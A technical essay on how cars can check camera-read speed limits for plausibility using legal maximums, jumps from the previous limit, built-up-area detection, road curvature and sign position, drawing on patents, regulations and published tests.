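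A simple precaution is to use the higher of the two maximums within a mile or so of a border, which leaves the rule slightly too loose on one side for a minute or two. This works only if both sides use the same unit. Speed limits change from miles to kilometres per hour when a car drives from Northern Ireland into the Republic of Ireland. If the British table were still active, the car would reject a genuine 100 km/h sign as 100 mph. It would also accept a 60 km/h sign as 60 mph, which is worse because the rule does not catch the error.

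The EU regulation allows the car to detect the country automatically or the driver to select it. A manual setting stays in place after a restart, so if the driver forgets to change it, it could be wrong for a whole trip abroad. Where limits differ between regions, the regulation lets manufacturers use the most common value in the country. That value is a reasonable guess for a default limit, but M should be the highest value in any region the car might be in.

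### A wrong or missing road class

Avelar notes that digital maps may lack local roads and can be slow to show changed limits. Missing local roads weaken the maximum rule on residential streets, where a high reading would be most dangerous. Without a road class, the rule can still use the state's highest limit. It would then reject 85 mph on an unmapped street in every state except Texas, but it would catch few smaller errors.

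The map doesn't need to be detailed to do better than that. According to the EU regulation, speed assistance may work with only the coordinates of urban and non-urban areas and of the main expressways and motorways. These are almost exactly the classes in a basic table of legal maximums. A camera that recognises the type of road, as Mobileye's newer system does, could fill remaining gaps.

A wrong road class is more harmful than a missing one because the software can't detect the error. Slip roads are a predictable source of false rejections because a driver joining a motorway may pass its first speed limit sign while the map still places the car on the ramp. Giving each slip road the higher maximum of the two roads it connects avoids these rejections but weakens the check on the ramp.

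The hardest case is a motorway running only a few metres from a side street. Highway 130 passes through towns such as Mustang Ridge and Lockhart, according to the Star-Telegram. The camera of a car on a neighbouring street might correctly read an 85 sign meant for the toll road. If the software has placed the car on the correct road, the maximum rule also rejects that reading.

When the position is uncertain, the rule can use the probabilities that the navigation system assigns to the candidate roads. Let pᵢ be the probability that the car is on road i, and Mᵢ that road's maximum. The support for a reading is the total probability of the roads where it would be lawful:

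S(r) = sum of pᵢ over all roads with r ≤ Mᵢ

The rule then rejects r if S(r) is below a threshold θ. Suppose the software gives a side street a probability of 0.7 and the toll road 0.3. A reading of 85 has a support of 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. If the probabilities are reversed, the support is 0.7 and the reading passes. A threshold of 0.9 would reject 85 in both cases. This keeps drivers on the side street from seeing a false limit, but it also discards the correct limit for drivers on the toll road whenever the position is doubtful. Other evidence can sharpen the probabilities. For example, a car that has been travelling at 75 mph for ten minutes is unlikely to be on a side street.

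### A legal cap or a tighter one

So far M has been the highest limit the law allows. A stricter design uses a lower cap, T, based on the limits authorities have posted on each class of road. NewsTalk 1290's *Texas highway hits 85 mph making it fastest road in America* reports that most Texas highways have a limit of 75 mph, with a few sections at 80 and only one stretch at 85. Setting T at 75 for the state's motorways would reject a 65 misread as 85 on nearly all of them.

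The legal cap should never reject a correct reading as long as the table, the position and the road class are right. The tighter cap, by design, rejects every genuine sign above T. Such signs are rare, so its average false rejection rate could be tiny, but the errors would all fall on the drivers who use those roads. Someone who commutes on Highway 130 would lose the correct limit every day. Listing the known exceptions solves this, but the list would need updating if Texas opened another road with a limit above T.

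Whether the tighter cap is worth using depends on how many correct readings it rejects for each error it catches. Let g be the share of all readings on that class of road that fall between T and M and come from genuine signs, and let e be the share that fall in the same range but are misreadings. Of the readings that T rejects and M would have passed, g / (g + e) are correct. If one reading in 1,000 is a genuine high limit and one in 10,000 is a false one, the tighter cap rejects ten correct readings for every error it catches. These rates are invented, but a carmaker could measure the real ones from recorded drives. On a residential street g may be close to zero, since 60 signs are very rare there, so the tighter cap would reject very few correct readings.

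Splitting a class can also make the cap tighter. North Dakota's interstates have a maximum of 80 mph, but News From The States reported a 55 limit in West Fargo and reduced limits around other cities. With a separate cap of 70 for interstates near cities, the rule would catch a 55 misread as 75. But the state extended several of these slower zones in August 2025, and the map would have to be updated after each change. As the classes get finer, the table becomes more like a map of individual speed limits and goes out of date just as quickly.

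The EU regulation favours the legal cap. It gives real signs with numbers precedence over any other information in the car. It also requires the system to determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and at least 80% on each of three road types. A cap that rejected lawful signs would worsen the car's result in that test, a problem that a legal cap with a correct table avoids.

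A carmaker can also use both values. The software would reject readings above M and accept those between T and M only if a second sign shows the same number. On Highway 130, this would delay the correct limit until the next sign instead of blocking it for 41 miles. The second-sign requirement would not protect against a misreading that the camera repeats at every sign, such as one caused by a fault in the classifier.

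## Rejecting sudden jumps from the previous limit

A jump rule compares each new reading with the limit the car has already accepted, so in its simplest form it needs neither a legal table nor a map. If the accepted limit is 35 mph and the camera reads 85, the change is 50 mph, and a rule that allows changes of up to 30 mph rejects it. The rule can also catch errors that stay below the legal maximum. On a rural Texas highway where the law allows 75 mph, a 35 misread as 75 passes the maximum rule but is still a jump of 40. The formula is:

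Reject r if |r − a| > J

r is the reading, a is the accepted limit and J is the largest change the rule allows. The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases count alike. Both limits have to be in the same unit. Otherwise, a change from 60 mph to 100 km/h at the Irish border would count as 40, when the actual difference is about 3 km/h.

### Choosing J from the way authorities sign roads

J, the largest change the rule accepts, should be at least as large as the changes authorities normally post, or the rule will reject correct signs. Official manuals give useful figures for these changes because drivers also cope badly with abrupt ones.

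The Texas Department of Transportation's *Speed Zone Design* comes closest to stating a value for J. It recommends that limits in neighbouring zones normally differ by no more than 15 mph. Where drivers' measured speeds change more sharply than that, engineers should add a transition zone at least about 0.2 miles long (12 seconds at 60 mph). A road that drops from 70 to 30 mph might have signs for 55 and 40 in between.

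The US sign manual contains a smaller figure, 10 mph, that is easy to misuse as a maximum jump. The 11th edition (December 2023), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), recommends an advance sign wherever the limit falls by more than 10 mph, but it doesn't cap reductions at that amount. A rule with J = 10 would therefore reject the drops that these signs warn drivers about. The Delaware Department of Transportation's *Delaware Administrative Code* uses the same figure for warning signs ahead of school zones, so large drops occur there too.

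The advance sign is still useful to a jump rule because it must show the same limit as the sign at the start of the zone, so a car that reads both has two separate readings of the lower limit. But the software must recognise that the first sign only announces the limit, or it will apply the limit too early.

Speed limits at roadworks in the United States usually drop in small steps. The Iowa Department of Transportation plans for reductions of no more than 10 mph and allows larger ones only where restrictive features of the site require them. In those cases, the limit should step down ahead of the site. The Maryland State Highway Administration's *Work Zone Speed Limits Guidelines* (2024) explain that after a large drop, such as 30 mph, cautious drivers slow down while aggressive ones continue at nearly their old speed, and the wider spread of speeds makes crashes more likely. Maryland allows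 a 15 mph reduction on 70 mph highways.

German practice depends on the type of road. Under the *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2001), the country's instructions to traffic authorities, as amended in April 2025, motorway limits should fall by at most 40 km/h per step. The distance between two signs, in metres, should be at least ten times the difference between their limits in km/h. After a stretch without a limit, the first sign should normally show 120. Signs leading to a limit of 60 could therefore show 120, then 80 at least 400 metres later, then 60 at least 200 metres after that.

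Authorities reserve stepped reductions for motorways and similar roads. Before a town, they may add intermediate limits only if drivers can't see the town sign in time, normally from at least 100 metres away. Otherwise the limit drops from 100 to 50 km/h at the sign. The *Whitepaper Baustellensicherung* (2023), a leaflet from a German supplier of road equipment, reports that roadworks on rural roads also no longer have a 70 sign before the 50. So J has to be at least 40 km/h on German motorways and at least 50 km/h on rural roads.

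A German motorway without a limit also leaves the formula without a number for a. One solution is to use 130, because the same instructions forbid authorities to post more than that. The first 120 sign then counts as a drop of 10. (The maximum rule can use 130 as its ceiling for posted signs too, even though the traffic regulation sets no general motorway limit.)

### Why a single threshold fails

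The biggest lawful changes are as large as many serious misreadings:

| Accepted limit (km/h) | Reading (km/h) | Change | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | +50 | Correct: the car leaves a German town |
| 100 | 50 | −50 | Correct: the car enters a town |
| 120 | 80 | −40 | Correct: motorway roadworks |
| 40 | 90 | +50 | Wrong: a repeated 40 sign misread |
| 30 | 80 | +50 | Wrong: a repeated 30 sign misread |
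| 80 | 60 | −20 | Wrong: a repeated 80 sign misread |

With J = 40, the rule rejects both dangerous misreadings but also the correct limits at the town boundary. With J = 50, it accepts all six rows. No value in between helps, because the formula gives the same result for a correct +50 and a false +50. The last row would pass at any value of J that is workable on German roads.

A ratio rule that rejects any increase to more than double the previous limit would sort these rows correctly, but it would also reject some lawful changes. In these rows, leaving town doubles the limit, while the two dangerous misreadings more than double it. But if the last street in town has a limit of 30, the limit lawfully changes from 30 to 100 on leaving, and the rule rejects it.

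When a car leaves a German town, the new limit of 100 km/h is often a default with no numbered sign. Applying the jump rule to it makes little sense, since the camera has read no digits that could be wrong. The software can make the default the accepted limit. If it misses the exit sign, however, the accepted limit stays at 50 km/h, and the next numbered sign looks like a larger jump than it is.

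### Separate thresholds for increases and decreases

The direction of a change matters because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. If the car wrongly accepts an increase, its cruise control may speed up. If it wrongly rejects a decrease, it may enter a town or a roadworks site at the old speed. Both mistakes leave the limit too high, and they call for a strict rule on increases and a lenient one on decreases:

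Reject r if r − a > U or a − r > D

U is the largest permitted increase and D the largest permitted decrease. D should be limited because a car that accepts a 30 km/h limit in the middle of a 120 km/h motorway may brake when the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

In the Ford patent *Device and method for traffic sign recognition*, Roeber, Gunia and colleagues (2015) propose a similar rule that compares the reading with the car's speed instead of the accepted limit. If the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the camera reads 30, the system can suppress the reading because the difference is so large. The patent gives only this example and no general threshold. The comparison works only for readings far below the car's speed, because a car crawling at 10 km/h in a motorway traffic jam can pass a genuine 120 sign.

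A strict cap on increases (U) conflicts with how authorities sign roads. The German rule on step size and the American advance sign apply only to reductions. At the end of a roadworks site or a town, the limit may rise in a single step. Authorities are therefore least likely to use steps for the increases that a cautious designer most wants to restrict.

Large increases in the speed limit mostly happen at recognisable places, so the check can keep U, the largest increase it accepts, small in general and raise it for a short distance after an event that could explain the change. Suppose U is normally 30 km/h but rises to 50 km/h for the first 300 metres after a town exit. The check then rejects a 40 misread as 90 in the town centre and accepts the change from 50 to 100 at the boundary. It would also accept a misreading of the same size within those 300 metres, which is a reason to keep the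 distance short.

After a turn, the accepted limit belongs to a different road and is a poor guide to the new road's limit. In the Bosch patent of 1998, a change of road cancels earlier limits. The car can detect a turn without a map from its steering angle and yaw rate, the speed at which it rotates around its vertical axis. But if the software discards the old limit at every turn, a car that turns every few blocks in a city will spend much of the journey without a working jump rule. Keeping the old limit but widening the threshold after a turn preserves some protection. After a turn from a 30 km/h street, U = 50 would still reject a reading of 90.

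A slip road onto a motorway justifies the widest threshold, since the limit can go from 50 to 130 or disappear. The jump rule can therefore catch few errors there, and the system has to rely mainly on the maximum rule.

### Signs that belong to the exit

Exit ramps cause errors that no choice of J, U or D will reliably catch. Roeber and colleagues note that limits on motorway exits often fall in steps. If a car stays on a 120 km/h motorway but its camera reads the ramp's signs, the recognized limit might drop to 100, then 80, then 60 km/h. The camera has read every sign correctly and each step is only 20 km/h, but the final limit is half the true one.

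The patent by Roeber and colleagues identifies which speed limit signs belong to an exit ramp. The camera finds the start and end of the exit from the lane markings. Limits can belong to the exit if they all stand on the right (in countries that drive on the right), the first is close enough to the start of the ramp, and the last is close enough to its end. The system withholds these limits while the car keeps to its lane or moves left. If the car moves right or the driver signals right, the system displays the last exit limit the car passed. It discards the exit limits once the car has passed the ramp. The patent gives no values for the distance constants and reports no test.

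In 2010, Bargeton and colleagues at Mines ParisTech built a prototype to address the same problem. It combined a camera that reads signs, a map with speed limits, and a detector for lane changes. The detector finds lane markings with a Hough transform, which counts how many edge points in the image lie on each possible straight line. It treats the lines with the most points as lane markings. The software tracks their positions over successive frames and registers a lane change when they drift far enough sideways.

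The sign reader also looks for the small arrow plate below a limit that applies only to the exit lane. With these inputs, the system moves between three states:

- In the standard state, it accepts limits from the camera if they have no such plate.
- After it detects an exit-lane sign, it still accepts only limits without a plate, but it is prepared for the car to leave the road.
- Once the car is in the exit lane, it accepts any decrease and ignores every increase.

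In the formula above, the exit-lane state sets U to zero and removes D, which is much stricter than a general jump rule. In the case described earlier, where the camera and map both gave 80 on an exit lane with a limit of 50, the exit-lane rule rejected the increase of 30 km/h, which most of the thresholds discussed so far would have accepted.

Bargeton and colleagues use this case to argue against systems based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. Each source assigns some belief to a limit and leaves the rest uncommitted. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera assigns a belief of 0.8 to a limit of 80 and the map assigns it 0.7. The combined belief in 80 is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Both sources give the same wrong limit, so combining them makes the system more confident in it. The rule avoids this because it uses the lane change, which neither source uses.

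The evidence for the prototype is thin. The group ran it in real time on a test car in several situations chosen as likely to cause trouble, and planned longer drives to tune its settings, but did not report how often the complete system was right. It reported only that the sign reader found and read about 90% of the main speed signs and detected about 80% of the exit-lane plates. If the reader reads a 50 and misses the plate, the standard state would accept the 50 as an ordinary limit on the main road. An ordinary jump rule with D = 50 would help here, because on a 110 km/h road it would reject the 50 as a drop of 60 km/h.

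The exit-lane rule fails on some ramps that lead to another fast road. The limit rises before the ramp ends, and the system will reject that correct increase until it leaves the exit-lane state.

### No earlier limit after start-up

When the driver starts the car, there may be no accepted limit, so the formula can't produce a result. Setting a = 0 at startup makes this worse, because with J = 40 km/h the software will reject a 50 sign in town and every higher limit after that.

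The simplest solution is to accept the first reading if it passes the other rules. The jump rule then can't catch an error in that reading, even though the next reading will be judged against it. If the first sign after start-up is a 35 altered with tape and the system reads it as 85, the jump rule will not reject it.

The car could instead store the limit from before it was parked. This works well if it was parked on a roadside, but poorly in a car park with exits onto two different roads, and not at all if a truck or ferry has moved the car. A limit from the map is a better starting value where one exists. Without a map, the software could treat the first reading as provisional, showing it to the driver but not passing it to the cruise control until a second sign shows the same limit. The driver may then have to set the speed by hand for the first few miles.

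### Lock-in after an error

Now suppose the car has accepted the false 85, and J is 30 mph. The next sign correctly shows 35. The difference is 50, so the rule rejects the new limit. It also rejects the 35 after that, and would reject a 45 or a 50. Only a limit of at least 55 can replace the 85, and an ordinary town street has no such sign, so the false limit stays in place.

The speed comparison in the Ford patent doesn't reliably end this lock-in. If the driver has adopted 85 mph as the set speed and the road is clear, the car is travelling at about 85 mph when the 35 mph limit appears. The car's speed then differs from the new limit by about 50 mph (80 km/h), the same difference as in the patent's example of a limit the system can suppress.

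A missed sign can also cause lock-in, even without a false reading. Take the Texas road with signs for 55, 40 and 30 after a 70 mph stretch, and let D be 15 mph, the state's normal maximum step. If a truck hides the 55, the 40 is 30 below the accepted limit and the 30 is 40 below, so the car rejects both and enters town with its accepted limit still at 70. It reaches the correct limit only if the camera reads all three signs. With the 90% recognition rate of the French prototype, and assuming independent misses, the probability is 0.9³, or about 73%. Without a jump rule, the car would need to read only the last sign and would be right 90% of the time. Raising D to 30 lets the car miss either of the first two signs, but not both, and increases the probability to 89%. A threshold for decreases should therefore allow for at least two normal steps.

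Removing D would fix the lock-in at 85, since the car would always accept the next 35, but it could also leave the car stuck at a limit that is too low. If the camera misreads an 80 km/h sign as 30, the car accepts the 30, and a strict U then rejects the next correct 80 because it is an increase of 50. On a quiet road, a limit that is too low is safer than one that is too high, but on a motorway a car driving at 30 km/h is a hazard.

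The accepted limit therefore needs to expire after a while. Bargeton and colleagues have a rule that does this by replacing an outdated limit with the map's. They designed it as a general update rule, but it would also end a lock-in without waiting for a sign within the threshold. It needs a map with a limit for that road, and it doesn't apply beside a parallel road with a different limit, where the car may well have already detected the wrong sign.

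A car without such a map can use the rejected readings instead. A single reading of 35 after an accepted 85 could be a misreading, but two in a row from different signs suggest that the 85 was wrong, and the car can then accept the 35. This works only if the car stores the rejected value until it reads the second sign. The two signs should also be some distance apart, because the same glare or dirt on the windscreen may affect the readings of a pair on either side of the road. The American advance sign and the limit sign that follows it are far enough apart.

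## Comparing the reading with built-up areas and road geometry

A zone rule can distinguish a lawful rise of 50 km/h at a town exit from a false one in the town centre, which a jump rule with a single threshold can't do. If the camera reads 100 km/h in the middle of a German town, the zone rule rejects the reading whatever the previous limit was. The zone rule only works if there is good evidence that the car is in a town.

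### How a car can tell that it is in a town

The town sign is the most direct evidence of a built-up area. In Germany it sets a default limit of 50 km/h, so detecting it gives the software both the zone and the limit. But if a truck hides the sign, the software will treat the town as open country until other evidence corrects the error. If the camera misses the sign at the far end of town, the software will keep applying town limits on the rural road beyond.

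Town boundaries on a map can be used even when the camera misses the sign. According to the Mercedes-Benz manual, the car can update the displayed limit when it enters or leaves a municipality without having detected a sign. TomTom's *Speed Limit Maps Improve mandatory Intelligent Speed Assistance and vehicle safety ratings* classifies about 60% of European speed limits as implicit, a category that includes limits that begin at town, residential-area and motorway entry signs. The figure warrants some caution because TomTom sells such maps and took it from its own data.

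The car can also assess the road from its appearance, as Mobileye's newer system does. In *Automatic road environment classification*, Tang and Breckon (2011) classified images from one forward-facing camera as off-road, urban, trunk road or motorway. Mohammad, Kaloskampis and Hicks (2015) used the same four classes. Their software divides each video frame into segments and compares them with the segments usually found on each type of road.

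Tang and Breckon's best result was about 90% correct, on the easier task of telling roads from off-road terrain. If a classifier did equally well at telling town from country, a strict zone rule would reject about 100 of every 1,000 correct readings of a 100 limit on rural roads. If the camera misread one sign in a hundred, the same rule could catch at most about ten errors in that many readings. Averaging the classifier's output over several seconds removes brief mistakes, but a rural road lined with houses may look urban in every frame.

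### Default limits and permitted ranges

Bahlmann and colleagues put German practice into a table that gives a range of speed limits for each street type. The table also covers signs that end an earlier limit, after which the street's default limit applies again.

| Street type | Permitted limits (km/h) | Limit after an end sign (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-calmed zone | 5–30 | 30 |
| Urban road | 5–60 | 50 |
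| Rural road | 5–100 | 100 |
| Highway | 5–130 | 130 |
| Motorway | 60–130 or no limit | No limit |

The default limit on an urban road is 50 km/h, but the range extends to 60 because a sign may set a higher limit. The motorway row also has a lower bound, which Bahlmann and colleagues base on the minimum speed for German motorways. This bound rejects a 130 sign misread as 30, but it would also reject a correctly read 40 at motorway roadworks.

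The zone rule can miss errors after an end sign. An end sign without a number has no digits to check, so the car takes the new limit entirely from the street type. If the map lists an urban street as rural, the car will accept 100 km/h in town after an end sign, because the zone rule checks this value against the same wrong street type.

American default speeds are a rougher guide. *Remote Estimation of Free-Flow Speeds* (2019) reports that many states assign 35 mph to urban roads and 55 mph to rural ones because measuring lane widths and curves is expensive, and that these values often don't match the speeds people drive. A zone rule for such a state could start from 35 mph in towns, but it would have to allow for faster roads with their own signs.

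### Why the upper bound has to be soft

Authorities can post higher limits on ring roads and wide dual carriageways in towns. If a German city signs such a road at 70 km/h, Bahlmann and colleagues' table gives the correct reading a weight of zero, however high the camera score is.

A road's appearance doesn't determine its speed limit either. For *Learning from Maps* (2016), researchers trained neural networks on street-view images and road data from a map. On a two-way road with one lane in each direction, the network predicted a limit of 30 mph where the true limit was 50. The researchers suggest that perhaps the limit should be 30. They may be right, but a car that rejected a reading of 50 for this reason would be rejecting the correct limit.

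Similar-looking streets can also have different limits. *Street design and driving behavior* (2025) matched 30 km/h streets in Milan with 50 km/h streets that looked alike in street-view images, and found that a lower limit alone was not enough to slow drivers down. A zone rule that relies on a scene classifier has little chance of catching a 30 misread as 50 on streets like these.

A soft bound allows for this by treating moderately high readings as doubtful instead of impossible. In a German town, for example, the rule could accept readings up to 50 km/h and require a second sign or a matching map limit for readings of 60 to 80 km/h. It could reject anything higher if the map and the camera both indicate that the car is in a town. If they conflict, using the wider range for rural roads reduces false rejections but lets more errors through.

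### How Nienhüser used the road type

Nienhüser (2014), in *Kontextsensitive Erkennung und Interpretation fahrrelevanter statischer Verkehrselemente*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses a less strict version of the range table, combining camera and map data with Dempster–Shafer theory. The method assigns part of the map's belief mass to the exact limit listed and the rest to the whole range for that type of road. Nienhüser does this because maps had only about 75% of German limits right, according to a figure he cites.

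In one of his examples, a car is 95% likely to be on a residential street with a listed limit of 30. With a confidence of 0.75 in the map data, the limit of 30 receives a belief of 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125. The rest of the 0.95, which is 0.2375, goes to the range from 5 to 50. The other 5% goes to a nearby motorway and is divided in the same way between its listed limit of 120 and the range from 60 upwards.

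In a separate example, the camera reads a sign as 80. The output assigns a belief of 0.91 to 80, 0.07 to 60, and 0.01 to the range from 100 to 130, and leaves 0.01 uncommitted. Nienhüser doesn't combine the two examples, but if they are combined, the conflict value k, which is the total belief in combinations that contradict each other, is about 0.98. Dempster's rule discards that 98% and scales up the rest, half of which supports 80. Without a further check, the method would choose 80 for a car that is almost certainly on a residential street.

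Nienhüser avoids this by rejecting the result when k exceeds a threshold. He also rejects it when even the best-supported limit has too little belief. The first condition works as a soft zone rule, because a reading outside the usual range fails only if the evidence for the street type is strong enough.

His system also adjusts the reliability it assigns to each source according to the conditions. The camera's reliability is 0.9 in dry daylight, 0.72 in rain, fog or dusk, and 0.45 at night, unless the sign is an illuminated display. At roadworks or near variable signs, the system ignores the map's limit but still uses the range for the road type. In one scene, the camera read a 60 sign at roadworks where the map listed 120. The correct reading caused no conflict because 60 lies within the motorway range.

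Nienhüser tested this combination on only four scenes. In a night scene, the belief in the correct limit of 120 was 0.09 with the camera alone and 0.79 with the map added. The scenes show that the method can keep correct limits under difficult conditions. But all four used the motorway range and none contained a confident misreading, so the method's ability to stop a false 90 in a town remains untested.

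The evidence for his roadworks detector is better. The detector looks for warning beacons and yellow lane markings and combines them over time. It correctly classified 97.2% of 3,838 frames from two test videos. It missed 42 of the 1,610 frames that showed roadworks and raised a false alarm in 64 of the other 2,228, some because of beacons on the opposite carriageway. A zone rule could use such a detector to remove the lower bound on a motorway when a work zone begins.

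*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a work-zone system that also combines sign readings with an assessment of the scene. The system accepts a temporary limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames and reading the same number in at least 80% of them. Like the voting in Mishra and colleagues' recogniser, this doesn't stop a number that is consistently misread.

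### A road test of context in France

Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai tested context over much longer distances in *A complete system to determine the speed limit* (2011). Their map component gives each possible limit a confidence based on the road type, whether the area is urban, whether there is a junction or motorway exit, and whether the map lists a limit. They first combined this with a plain sign reader, then added software that detects exit-lane plates and uses lane markings to work out whether the car has left the main road.

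The table gives the share of each route, in kilometres, on which the system had the correct limit.

| Route | Share in towns | Map alone | Map and camera | With exit plates and lane markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64.7 km) | 1% | 81% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 (20.3 km) | 86% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 (124.1 km) | 11% | 69% | 60% | 74% |
| 4 (54.9 km) | 11% | 65% | 56% | 84% |

Adding the plain sign reader to the map made the result worse on every route. Results improved only when the system could discard signs that belonged to another road. On the mostly urban route, the map alone was already right 98% of the time, so this filtering only brought the combined system back to that level. Puthon and colleagues point out that their map was up to date for the test roads, which can't be assumed in an older car.

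They also drove route 4 on a cloudy day. The map alone was right for 27% of the distance and the camera alone for 17%, but the combined system was right for 87%. One or both sources were right on at most 44% of the route, so the combined system must have found the correct limit on at least 43% of it when neither source had it. That is possible if both sources ranked the correct limit second, or if the system carried over an earlier limit, but it is surprising enough to treat the 87% with caution.

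### The sideways acceleration in a bend

Road geometry offers a check that needs no traffic law. A car driving at speed v around a bend of radius R constantly changes direction. In a short time t it covers a distance vt and turns through an angle of vt/R, measured in radians. Its velocity therefore changes sideways by v times that angle, or v²t/R. Dividing by t gives the sideways acceleration:

a = v²/R

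Solving for the radius gives R = v²/a. A lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s², slightly less than a third of gravity, is reasonable for a cruise control. At 85 mph (38.0 m/s), the bend needs a radius of 38.0²/3, or about 480 metres. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), about 80 metres is enough. The required radius grows with the square of the speed, so it is nearly six times as large at 85 mph as at 35 mph.

A geometry rule could compare the recognized limit with the curvature of the road ahead. If the map shows a bend with a radius of 80 metres just beyond a sign that the camera has read as 85 mph, the rule would reject the reading, because a car taking the bend at that speed would need a sideways acceleration of 18 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

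### Why a tight bend does not disprove a reading

A speed limit applies to a stretch of road, but a car may not be able to drive all of it at that speed. On undivided roads outside towns, the general limit is 60 mph in Britain and 100 km/h in Germany, and this covers many narrow, winding lanes. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 60 mph needs a bend radius of about 240 metres. A country lane with a 60 mph limit may have bends with a radius of 50 metres, which a car can take at about 27 mph with the same sideways acceleration.

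Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Even at 6 m/s², which most passengers would find alarming, a car travelling at 60 mph needs a curve radius of at least 120 metres, so the rule would still reject the lawful limit on that lane. Puthon and colleagues mention that authorities sometimes post a lower limit for a sharp bend, but where they don't, the higher limit still applies.

The opposite error, accepting a wrong reading, is just as common. Many residential streets are straight, so a geometry rule based on curves would accept a reading of 85 mph there. The rule would have helped against the altered 35 mph sign only if there had been a tight bend nearby.

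Curvature is therefore more useful for capping the car's speed than for rejecting a reading. The cruise control can hold the lower of the set speed and √(aR), the highest speed at which the car can take the bend without exceeding the chosen lateral acceleration. On the country lane, the car would keep 60 mph as the accepted limit and slow to 27 mph for the bend. If it had accepted a false limit of 85 mph, the cap would still slow it to 35 mph for a bend with an 80-metre radius, but it would accelerate towards 85 mph again on the next straight.

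The cap has to act early because slowing from 85 to 35 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 300 metres. A camera often can't see that far around a hillside or through trees, but curvature values from the map can cover the distance if the map places the car on the correct road.

*ISA²* (2018) makes a similar distinction between the legal limit and the speed that suits the situation. It describes networks trained to estimate a suitable speed from the camera image, either directly or after dividing the scene into labelled regions such as road and vehicles. Such an estimate could lower the car's speed, as the curve cap does. But the estimate would be a poor reason to reject a sign, since a suitable speed in heavy traffic may be far below a correct limit.

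The free-flow speed, the average speed on a road without congestion or bad weather, has another drawback. The network in *Remote Estimation of Free-Flow Speeds* predicts it from aerial images and basic road data, but the posted limit is one of its inputs. If the car gave the network a false reading of 85, the prediction might rise too, so it would not be an independent check on the reading.

### Lanes, barriers and junctions

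The layout of a road is a better check on a high reading than its curves are. A central barrier and several lanes in each direction make a limit of 120 km/h plausible, while a junction with traffic lights or a row of parked cars makes it doubtful. No single feature is decisive, so a cautious rule would reject the reading only if several of them contradict it.

Lane count is most useful for telling highways from residential streets. *Enhanced free space detection in multiple lanes based on single CNN* (2019) examined several hundred images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. Every road labelled as a highway was one-way with more than one lane, and the residential streets had two-way traffic or a single lane. But the "city street" label covered both two-way roads and roads with several lanes in one direction. Towns are most likely to post higher limits on city streets, so lane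 count helps least where the zone rule is already uncertain.

Central barriers can be hard to recognise in images. *Advancing Object Detection in Transportation with Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)*, a 2024 review with its own tests, describes how ChatGPT-4 filled in a road inspection checklist from photographs without special training. ChatGPT-4 mistook low medians for painted lines and sometimes counted moving vehicles as parked. A car that mistook a median for a painted line would treat a dual carriageway as an undivided road and might reject its correct limit. Systems built for the task may do better, but a low kerb seen from a distance takes up little of any image.

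Service roads are especially difficult because they run beside a faster road and share much of its scenery. *ISA²* cites them as a case where the limit drops sharply although the car is only a few metres from the highway. *RoadBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that process images and text, includes a task where the model must determine from a driver's view of a Chinese road whether the car is on the main road or the service road.

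### Whether the sign belongs to the car's road

A sign's position can show whether it applies to the car. In Germany, a sign beside the road applies to all lanes, while signs on a gantry apply to the lanes beneath them. Nienhüser's software estimates the distance to a sign from its width in the image and its known real width, then compares the sign's position with the detected lanes. It assigns all the signs on a gantry to lanes together, choosing the distance at which they fit the lanes best.

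He tested this on about five minutes of video from a motorway near Frankfurt with two to four lanes. The software made 627 assignments because it repeated the calculation as the car approached each sign. Of the 364 within the lane detector's 60-metre range, 92% were correct, compared with 75% beyond it. There were no errors at 30 metres or less, so a car can improve its result by waiting until it is close to the sign.

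With a single camera, the software has to assume the sign's size to calculate its distance. A plate 420 mm wide at 28 metres looks as wide as a 600 mm plate at 40 metres. A sensor that measures distance removes this ambiguity, so the software can use the plate's size to check the reading. Nienhüser lists German supplementary plates as 420 mm wide for speeds from 20 to below 50 km/h, 600 mm for 50 to 100 and 750 mm above that. If a 420 mm plate hangs below a sign that the camera has read as 100, the reading may be wrong.

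US patent 10223600, *Method and device for recognizing traffic signs for a vehicle*, uses radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to help determine which roadway a sign belongs to. The sensor can measure the sign's size, position, distance and orientation, and can detect bridge-like structures, lane boundaries and the vehicle ahead. The processor compares at least one of these measurements with the road location from the navigation system and calculates a probability, which it combines with the camera image to assign the sign to a roadway. If the sign belongs to another roadway, the processor ignores it when controlling the car.

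This could stop a car from applying a correctly read 85 that belongs to the toll road beside its street, an error that a vocabulary test or a loose jump rule may not catch. Measuring the vehicle ahead may also help with signs attached to trucks, which Mercedes-Benz lists as a source of error, because these signs don't approach at the car's own speed as fixed signs do. The 35 sign altered with tape would still pass the test in the patent, since it stands where the authorities put it.

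### Inputs that fail together

A second source adds little protection if the same fault affects both, and many of the inputs for zone and geometry rules come from the same camera that reads the signs.

| Evidence | Usual source | Faults that can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Town sign, road type from the scene | Sign-reading camera | Fog, glare, dirty windscreen |
| Lane markings, barriers, roadworks beacons | Sign-reading camera | The same, plus snow on the road |
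| Town boundary, curvature ahead, junctions | Map and position | Old map, wrong road |
| Sign distance and size | Radar or lidar | Faults in that sensor |
| Curvature of the bend the car is in | Speed and yaw rate | Faults in those sensors |

A road-type classifier could catch some sign-reading errors even if it uses the same camera as the sign reader. Tape on a sign changes only a small patch of the image, so the classifier could still use the houses, pavements and parked cars to expose a false 85 on an ordinary street. Fog, low sun or a dirty windscreen affects the whole view, so the classifier may fail when the sign reader is least reliable. In those conditions the software should treat the road type as unknown, even if the classifier still produces an answer.

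Some cars rely on a camera alone. Among the 56 cars that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, assessed in 2019, TomTom counted 26 with camera-only systems and 17 that used map data. A camera-only car can apply all the zone rules described here except those that need a map boundary, but one dirty patch of glass may disable both these rules and the sign reader.

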